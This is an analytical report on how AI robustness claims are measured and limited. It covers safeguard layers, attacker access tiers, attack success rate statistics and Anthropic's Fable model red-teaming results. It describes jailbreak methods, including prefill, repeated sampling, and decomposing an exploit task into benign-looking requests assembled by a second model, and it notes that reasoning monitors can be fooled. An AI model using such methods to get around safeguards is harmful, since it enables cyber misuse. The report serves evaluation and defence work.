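# How system cards, jailbreak competitions and government tests limit their claims about AI robustness

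## What a robustness claim covers and what access an attacker can have

Companies that offer large language models to the public, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, try to keep those models from helping with serious harm, such as making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. Safeguards are all the measures that keep users from getting such help. A jailbreak is a way of prompting or using a model that gets it to help anyway, and the harder jailbreaks are to find, the more robust the model is. Developers make claims about robustness in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to report its tests. Government institutes run their own tests, and some firms hold competitions in which outsiders attack models for rewards.

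A model may look very robust in its system card on the same day that someone posts screenshots of it writing harmful text. Often both are accurate, because they concern different requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, explained this pattern from the experience of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff try to break the safeguards of most leading developers. Companies focus on a narrow set of misuse requests, so one model's safeguards lasted about five hours on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful material.

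In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, for example, Anthropic judged the model's cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Shortly after the model's release on June 9, 2026, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. The cryptographer Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the model's restriction on cyberattacks had failed within days. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, that separate systems guarding against the worst uses had stayed in place, and that the answers contained nothing beyond public information. The point about separate systems follows from the design of Fable 5, but the claim that the answers were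 harmless rests on Anthropic's own reading of them.

### The layers of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes safeguards as complementary layers, since each has known weaknesses.

Refusal training modifies the model itself. After a model has been trained on a large amount of text, developers train it to imitate examples of declined requests, then reward the kinds of answers that human or AI raters prefer. This changes how the model behaves without removing the information it learned. A reworded request can sometimes elicit that information, and further training can undo the refusals altogether. In some experiments, a few dozen harmful examples were enough to do this.

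Classifiers are automated detectors that check what a user sends and what the model writes back, and they can stop an exchange even when the model would have complied. Fable 5 uses two in sequence for cybersecurity. The first is a probe, a small detector that screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). It makes sense to run the probe first because it takes little compute. If the probe flags something, a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier checks it too, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Some bypasses therefore reach only this "safety margin" and nothing the company considers dangerous.

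What happens after a block depends on the product. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. The API, which programmers use to send requests to the model, returns a refusal unless the customer has opted into the same fallback. The deployed system can therefore give users answers from two models under one name. That may be why Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers in Pliny's screenshots.

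Apps also carry a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 99.53% with a near-final version of the one on claude.ai, the company's consumer site. The failure rate fell from about one in nineteen to about one in two hundred. Both tests left out the classifiers and used single messages, with no attacker trying again after a refusal.

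Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning monitor checks that text for signs of harmful intent. The Forum lists such monitoring among its research directions, gives early examples from OpenAI and Meta, and warns that models may come to produce reasoning that looks benign while hiding harmful intent.

Account monitoring is slower than the other safeguards. Staff and automated tools search stored conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, and the developer can then close the accounts involved. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of customer data with Fable for this purpose, and conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the change had real downsides with customers. Monitoring after the fact can't prevent the first harmful answer, and a test that counts only harmful answers doesn't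 measure whether the developer catches the attacker a week later.

### What an attacker can touch

How many of these layers an attacker has to get past depends on what access they have. The tiers below run from least control to most, with vetted customers in a separate last row.

| Attacker access tier | What the attacker controls | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Their own messages | Every layer, including the developer's system prompt |
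| API | Also the system prompt and the conversation history | Refusal training, classifiers, monitors |
| Prefill | Also the start of the model's reply | Classifiers and monitors; refusal training is weaker |
| Fine-tuning service | Also examples for further training | Classifiers, monitors and any screening of the training data; refusal training may be gone |
| Downloaded weights | Everything | Refusal training, until the attacker removes it |
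| Vetted customer | Usually the same as the API | Refusal training, monitors and whichever classifiers the developer leaves on |

A customer on the API writes the system prompt, so they don't face whatever protection the claude.ai prompt gives. According to Anthropic's API documentation, the customer also supplies the earlier turns of the conversation with each request, and a program can send thousands of these requests. Anthropic has recently restricted this slightly. According to its *Release notes*, Fable 5.2 returns an error when a customer edits the system prompt or an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn. Anthropic presents the limit on rewriting earlier turns as a measure against distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's outputs, so any benefit against jailbreaks would be a by-product.

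Prefill lets the customer write the opening of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Programmers ordinarily use it for tasks such as forcing an answer into a fixed format. It bears directly on refusal training because the model no longer determines how its answer begins, though a classifier that checks the output still processes the text. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support this tier of access, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents.

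With a fine-tuning service, the customer submits examples and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. The developer still hosts the copy and can run classifiers around it. It can also screen the customer and the data, or compare the model's behavior before and after training. The Forum describes these as steps developers could take, so a given service may not take all of them.

Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can run it on their own machines without the developer's classifiers and monitors, and the developer can't fix it later. Davies reported much less progress on safeguarding these models than closed ones, since an attacker can remove any guardrail. A developer might still limit what the model knows by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or trying to make the model unlearn it. The Forum is cautious about both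 methods because users can supply the missing knowledge themselves, and a modest amount of further training may restore what a model has unlearned.

Vetted customers get fewer safeguards by design. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic relaxes some of the biology safeguards for life scientists who pass its verification program, and it plans an equivalent for cybersecurity. A vaccine researcher has good reasons to ask about pathogens. But an attacker who gets past the identity check or breaks into an approved laboratory's account would have the same access, and no robustness figure for Fable 5.1 measures how hard either is to do.

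### What a tester can touch

Testers do not necessarily have the same access as attackers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of access developers can give outside evaluators and proposes three standard levels for describing it. Some of this access goes well beyond what any customer gets: a helpful-only model (a version without the training to refuse), a switch that turns the classifiers off, the classifiers' verdicts on each message, and the model's internal activations. Such access helps testers determine whether a model gave a poor answer to a dangerous question because of its safeguards or because it could not give a better one.

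Extra access can also reveal weaknesses that outsiders cannot exploit. Anthropic found Mythos 5 somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Agno records that Claude 4.6 and later models do not allow prefilling. If that is also true of Mythos 5, its customers cannot use these attacks, and we learn very little about the product's robustness from this finding about the model.

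Testers seem more often to get less access than an attacker would, and especially less time. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Anthropic disclosed similar limits in its reward program for people who break the Fable 5 safeguards. Participants had no API access, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block. The public half of the program attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar but not identical defenses. An ordinary API customer can automate attacks and resend an earlier version of a conversation, so the participants' failure to find a universal jailbreak in roughly 100,000 attempts is weaker evidence about that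 customer than the number of attempts suggests.

### Kinds of attack

A universal jailbreak is, roughly, one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over the many exchanges a real project would need. A task-specific jailbreak works on only one task. The threshold between the two varies by document. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic used "universal" only for methods that unblock most or all cyber tasks, but in its statement three days later it used the word for methods that unblock a wide range of them. A method that worked on half the tasks would plausibly meet the later definition but not the earlier one, so a claim that no universal jailbreak was found should include the definition used.

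Attacks also differ in whether they respond to the target. A static attack is fixed in advance. In one static test, an outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the harmful single-message cyber requests. An adaptive attack changes with what the target does. Anthropic built one by having a helpful-only model act as a human attacker, with up to 400 turns and the ability to go back and try another approach whenever the safeguards block it. That attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. The two tests used different tasks, so the difference in results does not isolate the effect of adapting. A developer can prepare for any attack that is already public, and a good static score may reflect little more than that preparation. Both kinds of test usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals on which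 someone judged the attack to have succeeded.

Agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection, is a separate problem from jailbreaking, though system cards often cover both in the same chapter. An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or an email account. The hijacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, to make the agent act against its user. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here, and the hijacker may have no account with the developer. A model that resists hijacking well may not resist jailbreaks well, or the reverse. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are Anthropic's most robust models so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but without a system prompt they gave harmful responses to plain harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

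### Six things that every claim fixes

Any claim that a model is robust, or that someone has broken it, holds for particular values of six variables, even if its author doesn't state them. Comparing two claims that differ in any of these variables requires further argument.

1. System version. This means the model together with its classifiers, system prompt and fallback, and a product name does not pin it down. Anthropic added a new cyber classifier to Fable 5 within three weeks of launch. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

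2. Access tier. Anthropic notes that system prompts and classifier settings vary from one of its products to another, so a result from the app may not carry over to the API even when the attacker does the same things in both.

3. Harm area. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5 do not cover scams without malware, theft from crypto wallets or cheating in games, as Anthropic explained when it published their scope. Other classifiers block some of these, and some Anthropic does not consider harmful.

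4. Attacker effort. Hours and number of attempts matter, as do skill and whether the attacker can see what triggered a block. Anthropic said it expected the Fable 5 cyber classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. A team that broke them after a month would not have contradicted that.

5. Success criterion. AISI's testers got Fable 5 to answer single cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task out of it, but they could not reliably get a long task completed. "Broken in hours" and "not yet broken" both describe that test, depending on what counts.

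6. Date. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defenses improve, which means that a result goes out of date even if the developer changes nothing.

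## When two attack success rates can be compared

Two teams can run the same attack on the same model and report very different success rates if one of them allows more tries or judges the answers more leniently. In a 2024 workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argued that people generally should not compare attack success rates across time, settings or systems. Their later paper, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), sets out conditions under which a difference between two rates can support a conclusion about the models or the attacks.

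### What the rate estimates

The argument compares attack success rates to survival rates in medical trials. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one, doctors use those percentages to estimate how future patients will do. They would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part. Attack success rates are estimates too, but papers often leave unclear what they estimate, so similar mismatches go unnoticed.

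Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity with a threat model in three parts.

- The success criterion determines which answers count as harmful for a given request. It is an ideal, something like the verdict of an expert who applies the developer's policy correctly.
- The distribution of goals is the wider population of harmful requests that the test requests are supposed to represent.
- The conditions cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information, such as whether they can develop the attack on the target itself or only on some other model.

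An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds on a goal drawn at random, given a distribution of goals, a criterion for success and a rule for combining several tries. In a test, a list of requests stands in for the distribution and a judge stands in for the criterion. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

Two attack success rates can be compared fairly only if they estimate quantities it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its quantity well (measurement validity). Testing more requests reduces random error but does not help meet either condition.

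Attack success rates often can't be meaningfully compared across harm areas. If a model complies with more requests about crime than about hate speech, the crime requests may have been easier, since nobody calibrates difficulty across areas. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets of requests reflected what real users ask, but it would then describe ordinary use, not how hard the safeguards are to break.

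A list of requests can also be a poor measure of its harm area, in which case a high success rate is little evidence about safety. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, a category from OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against the policy. They concluded that answering would clearly break the policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would clearly be fine in two.

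### One try or many

The name "attack success rate" is itself misleading, because the rate usually counts goals and not attacks. If an attacker gets several tries at each goal, testers commonly count the goal as achieved when any one of them works. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so at least one succeeds with probability

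1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the attack success rate for a single try is 1%. With K = 392 independent tries, the rate is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, although each try still has a 1% chance of success.

Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. They sampled eight answers to each request under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one for the judge. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, they reported a success rate of 0.89, against 0.31 for an older method that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But the older method got only one answer per request, although it had gone through 500 candidate strings in its search. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer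 test would have counted a success if any of 392 of those strings worked. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) lists the same mixing of single-try and many-try attacks among the field's common problems.

Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment to see how much the extra tries had contributed. With one answer per request, the success rate on the 13B model stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings. With 49 answers per request, it rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness made success less likely on many requests, but on others it raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small value, which adds up over 49 tries.

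They then sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting and without any jailbreak. At least one answer succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others under 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. Llama 2 is also far too old for us to infer much about current models from this result. But anyone who reports a many-try rate for a jailbreak should also report the rate for sending the plain request the same number of times.

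Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, got a similar result at an ordinary randomness setting. Llama 2 7B gave no successful answers to their 50 plain requests when asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and one author estimated the share at about 42% from an informal reading.

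The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, but real requests vary. Two models that each comply with 1% of requests on a single try can have different rates after 392 tries. If every request has a 1% chance on each try, about 98% of requests will succeed at least once. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, the rate stays at 1%. Converting a single-try rate into a many-try rate therefore requires knowing how the chances vary across requests.

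The ranking of attacks can change for the same reason. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that random changes to spelling and capitalization did worse than a trained attack model on the first try against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. They also tried to predict the success rate after 1,000 tries from the first 100. When they applied the simple formula to each request's observed success rate, the prediction was off by 12 percentage points on average. Such predictions tend to be too low because a request that works once in a thousand tries will usually fail all of the first hundred, and the formula then gives a success rate of zero.

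Their own method fits a Beta distribution to the requests' chances of success per try, which cut the average error to 1.7 points. Under this model, the share of requests that still fail after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. If 30% still fail after 100 tries and α is 0.5, about 9.5% should still fail after 1,000.

Results for a commercial model are similarly uneven. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that, without safeguards, hijacking an agent through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success in every scenario, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others or the attempts far from independent.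 With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%, and in a constrained coding environment no attack worked in 200 attempts. Anthropic published all of these results, and 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% and 78.6% are each a correct success rate for the same model under different conditions.

Success rates are also hard to compare when an attack has several variants. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested 36 variants of an attack that disguises requests in a code on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The variants succeeded on 16% of the 100 requests on average and the best one on 81%, but at least one variant worked on every request. The 81% is probably the relevant figure for a claim about universal jailbreaks, since it describes one reusable method, while the 100% applies to an attacker who keeps switching methods.

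Chouldechova and colleagues treat a one-try rate and a many-try rate as not comparable. That seems slightly too strict, because extra tries can't lower a rate. Suppose the same attack succeeds on 50% of goals against model A after one try, and on 40% of the same goals against model B after a hundred tries, as scored by an accurate judge. Then B is more robust than A at both one try and a hundred. The comparison on Llama 2 can't be justified this way, because the method with more tries also had the higher rate.

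Readers can compare two rates only if they can find out how each was produced. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the rate's definition ambiguous and its calculation missing from the published code. Promptfoo, a company that implements published attacks, reports in *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* that it regularly has to reconstruct undisclosed details before it can reproduce a rate.

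### When the judge makes mistakes

Two tests can match in every respect discussed so far and still mislead, because judges make errors and may make different ones on different models. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. For one try per goal, the expected reported rate is

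TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected reported rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The reported rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. System B looks 14 percentage points less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge, which misses more real successes on A and raises more false alarms on B. Readers can't detect this if the developer reports only that the judge is 80% accurate. If the developer reports both error rates for each system, readers can calculate the true success rate as (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which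 is 0.5 for both. FAR.AI, a research organization whose leaderboard a later section covers, measured error rates for its judge.

False positives matter most for robust models. If the true success rate were 1% on both systems, the same judge would report about 17% for A and 31% for B, and nearly all of each figure would be error. Repeated tries increase the error. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate would count about 39.5% of goals as broken after 50 failed tries each, if its errors were independent.

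There is good evidence that judges treat models differently. In an earlier jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that both of their judges often misclassified one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Which of two other Claude models looked more vulnerable depended on the judge. Attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with ChatGPT as the judge.

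A larger audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models. One widely used judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model, in a sample where guessing would score 50%. Correcting for false alarms also changed the ranking of the attacks. In one comparison, a method that samples many answers went from the most successful to the least. The judge would probably score higher in an ordinary test, because people labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals.

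Some disagreements between judges come from different success criteria. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. When any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, an attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time, the highest rate of the eight. When a language model had to find the answer specific and convincing, the same attack succeeded 2.7% of the time and came last. The team read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. They claim no statistical significance and the models are old, but chance seems unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points. Checking for refusal phrases was clearly the worse measure of harm here. In less obvious cases, only independent human labels can show which judge is wrong.

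### Adding access tiers to the conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues limit their setup to prompt attacks, which a person or an attacking model sends through an app or the API. They think measurement theory would also help with attacks that use fine-tuning or the model's weights, but these need a different setup, which they don't develop.

The conditions also include the attacker's access tier (app, API or prefill), because it determines what the attacker can change and how many tries are practical. The attack by Huang and colleagues, for example, needs control over the decoding settings. Someone who can only type messages into an app doesn't have that control, so the attack's 0.89 success rate is not an estimate of what that person could achieve.

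Fine-tuning attacks are harder to compare because the attacker changes the model before sending any harmful request. The success rate would have to describe the copies an attacker could train, and the conditions would have to include the number of training examples, the cost and any screening by the developer. With downloaded weights, the attacker can try as often as their computers allow, so computing time or money would measure effort better than the number of tries.

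The reported conditions must also include which safeguards were on. Anthropic notes in the Fable 5.1 system card which configuration each test used, Fable 5.1 or the less restricted Mythos 5.1. But its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' own publications or from public leaderboards, so readers have to check whether the conditions match.

These requirements don't fully apply to red teaming that only aims to find a working attack. One confirmed jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, however many tries it took. The success criterion still matters. The dispute over Pliny's screenshots, for example, was partly about whether the answers were harmful at all. If a jailbreak has been found for one model but not for another, the reason may simply be that more people attacked the first.

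## Anthropic's system cards for the Claude Fable models

Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. Each card also covers the matching version of Claude Mythos. The attack results below come from the June and September cards and mostly concern cybersecurity. They may not apply to Fable 5.2.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

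In all three releases, Fable and Mythos have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable has extra classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and work on rival frontier models. In June, the only customers with access to Mythos were Project Glasswing partners, who defend critical software. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs.

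Anthropic uses the name Mythos in two ways in the September card. In the summary, it says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive" safeguards, but in the notes on its evaluations it says the model has none. The summary probably refers to the product and the notes to the version that Anthropic tested. The two may not differ for cybersecurity, since Anthropic adds that its results with safeguards off reflect what customers with cyber access get. A life scientist may still face classifiers that the test version lacked. Even the test version kept its refusal training, so "no safeguards" means something like "no classifiers".

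| Test | Fable 5 card (June) | Fable 5.1 card (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattacks | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off |
| Classifier coverage | Fable 5's cyber safeguards, on one benchmark | Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 with cyber safeguards | Fable 5.1 with cyber safeguards |
| Contracted testers | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Fable 5.1 with cyber safeguards |
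| Harmful requests, API | Mythos 5 without classifiers; Fable 5 apparently with them | The shared model, without production classifiers |
| Harmful requests, claude.ai | Fable 5 with classifiers, fallback model and system prompt | Fable 5.1 with system prompt, without production classifiers |
| Outside prompt-injection benchmark | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |

### What the classifiers flag when nobody is attacking

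Coverage is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifiers flag when nobody is trying to get past them. In September, Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's coverage test for harmful cyber activity. The closest result in the June card is from ExploitBench, where a model has to turn known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. A real user would have kept the work done before the flag, though much of it may have been harmless preparation.

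A classifier can achieve high coverage by blocking too much. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks, and expects this to interfere with some harmless work. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, two other recent Claude models. A comparison of two products' robustness should therefore include their false positives.

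The September card also reflects a change in what the classifiers are supposed to block. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic considers mainly useful to defenders. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they lack the source code. Some answers that would have counted as breaks in June were therefore allowed in September. For example, Anthropic explained when it restored Fable 5 that the Amazon report behind the June export-control order described a way of getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

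### Anthropic's automated attacker

In June, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7, acting as an automated attacker, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks. Anthropic had chosen tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would indicate working safeguards rather than a lack of skill. The same attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, with those models' default safeguards on.

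The fall from 57% to 5% is good evidence that Fable 5's classifiers made this kind of attack much harder, since the attacker and the tasks were the same. But other attackers, such as a person with a different style of attack, might succeed more than 5% of the time. Anthropic built this attacker as part of its work on improving the classifiers, and it trained the classifiers on attacks from its automated red teamers. Anthropic thinks the remaining 5% matters little because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

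The September version of the test, rewind-attacker, works in much the same way, and the attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it. Each task runs in an isolated environment and has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a victim's files or copying data out of a network. This check is more reliable than a language model that rates how harmful an answer looks, but Anthropic also needs a grader to catch runs that pass the check without doing the task.

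Anthropic had improved the isolation since its previous report, and this change broke two of the tasks. It removed those, added seven others and upgraded the grader. Then it ran the new test eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. That comparison is fair because both models faced the same test, but the September results can't be fairly compared with the 5% from June because the test had changed. The old scores can't be converted into new ones either, since neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 was among the four models.

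The June results are for Fable 5 without the classifier that Anthropic added for the July relaunch. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that this classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

### Outside testers in June

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the safeguards. In June, most of them tested a variant of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The safeguards could not be identical because the probe reads a model's internal activations, so Anthropic had to train a separate one for Opus 4.8.

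Trajectory Labs, one of these firms, found a method that got the variant to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. Its testers had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five more days to adapt it to the launch version. They also jailbroke the variant on several simpler tasks, but those methods did not work on other tasks. They then spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a published technique, which produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

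Two other firms had less success. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to create ransomware and failed. Anthropic expected the safeguards to survive several days of expert attack, much longer than 20 hours, so this result mostly rules out easy breaks. ALICE found that the classifiers were inconsistent about borderline requests, but it could not get the model to complete any of the tasks.

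Anthropic ran the reward program with the red-teaming company Gray Swan, and it involved many more people. Participants worked inside a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They could write the system prompt and get help from other models, as long as the tested model did the essential intellectual work. Two of the roughly 100,000 attempts in the public half succeeded. Both were on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each needed changes specific to its task.

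Anthropic estimated the public effort at around 1,000 hours, or an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Many of the attempts must have been quick variations, since nobody can steer an agent through a long attack in that time. The private half, which tested Fable 5 itself, received only 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. Anthropic restricted this half to verified participants and later began paying them by the hour, because the task was so hard that they might otherwise have lost interest.

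### Outside testers in September

For Fable 5.1, the outside testers attacked the actual model behind its own cyber safeguards.

| Tester | Effort | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks on four tasks | Anthropic reviewed the transcripts |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon | 10a Labs reported its own finding |
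| Gray Swan | Automated attacker on 24 code scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploits; useful answers to two questions | Card does not specify |

Trajectory Labs had to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and they found no universal jailbreak. They submitted 11 candidate breaks, but Anthropic concluded that its policy allows the requests in all of them.

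In one case, Fable 5.1 had identified a vulnerability and patched it. In the other ten, the testers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. When they stated the goal, the safeguards blocked the requests. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, with the help of a less capable model. In three of the four, the less capable model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's generic material. In the fourth, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components in separate conversations and ran the script that combined them, while the other model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target.

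Anthropic doesn't count these as jailbreaks because the second model always supplied the critical steps and the testers had to do a lot of manual work. It also expects that weaker models would get comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, the attackers gained nothing from Fable 5.1, and it hardly matters whether the method is called a jailbreak. But Anthropic describes no test of this expectation. A natural check would have been to run the weaker model alone on the same four tasks.

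Anthropic is also inconsistent. In the same part of the card, it includes pipelines of several models in its definition of a jailbreak, and in June it let its automated attacker divide tasks into smaller pieces because real attackers could do the same. An attacker only needs the finished exploit, whichever model wrote each part. It seems fairer to report both results: no exploits from Fable 5.1 alone, and four with a second model. Readers can't calculate an attack success rate from either result, because Anthropic gives the number of tasks with candidate breaks but not the number attempted.

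Gray Swan wrote the tasks and tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, an automated attacker that it trains partly on methods from its public competitions. In the code scenarios, Shade got the model to find vulnerabilities and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic permits. The conversation test used 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have legitimate as well as harmful uses. Shade got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. If the harmful questions were a random sample from a wider population, a true success rate of 3% would still produce zero successes in 100 about one time in twenty.

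Anthropic describes its outside testers as contracted, so it was presumably paying for these tests. A red-teaming firm has some reason to avoid embarrassing a client, but it also has to protect its reputation for finding breaks. A larger limitation is that the descriptions of the September tests give hours or numbers of prompts but not the access tier. The volume of requests suggests something like API access. The internal attacker could see its blocks, but it is unclear whether the outside testers could see which classifier had blocked them.

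### From no universal jailbreak to no critical one

In the June card, Anthropic reported that the public reward program had produced no universal jailbreaks. Three days later, it said that none of its testers, including the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff, had found one. According to Penligent, a security vendor, Anthropic put the testers' combined effort at thousands of hours.

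The September card's main claim is that Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and still has none for Fable 5. The term comes from a scale based on how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic gives the example of a universal jailbreak that is easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage.

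The September claim is weaker. If a model has no universal jailbreak, it has no critical one of the kind in Anthropic's example. But the September claim would still be true if an expert team found a universal jailbreak too obscure or laborious to be critical.

A severity scale is still useful, because calling a jailbreak "universal" gives little indication of how much harm it could do. Anthropic argued when it published the scale that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe severity. But a claim about the top of the scale is much more useful when readers also know what testers found at lower levels, and the robustness section of the September card doesn't list those findings. It does report that one firm, Trajectory Labs, found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours of work.

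### Harmful requests without the classifiers

Both cards also report tests of how the model responds to plainly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Each score is the share of responses that did not help with the harm.

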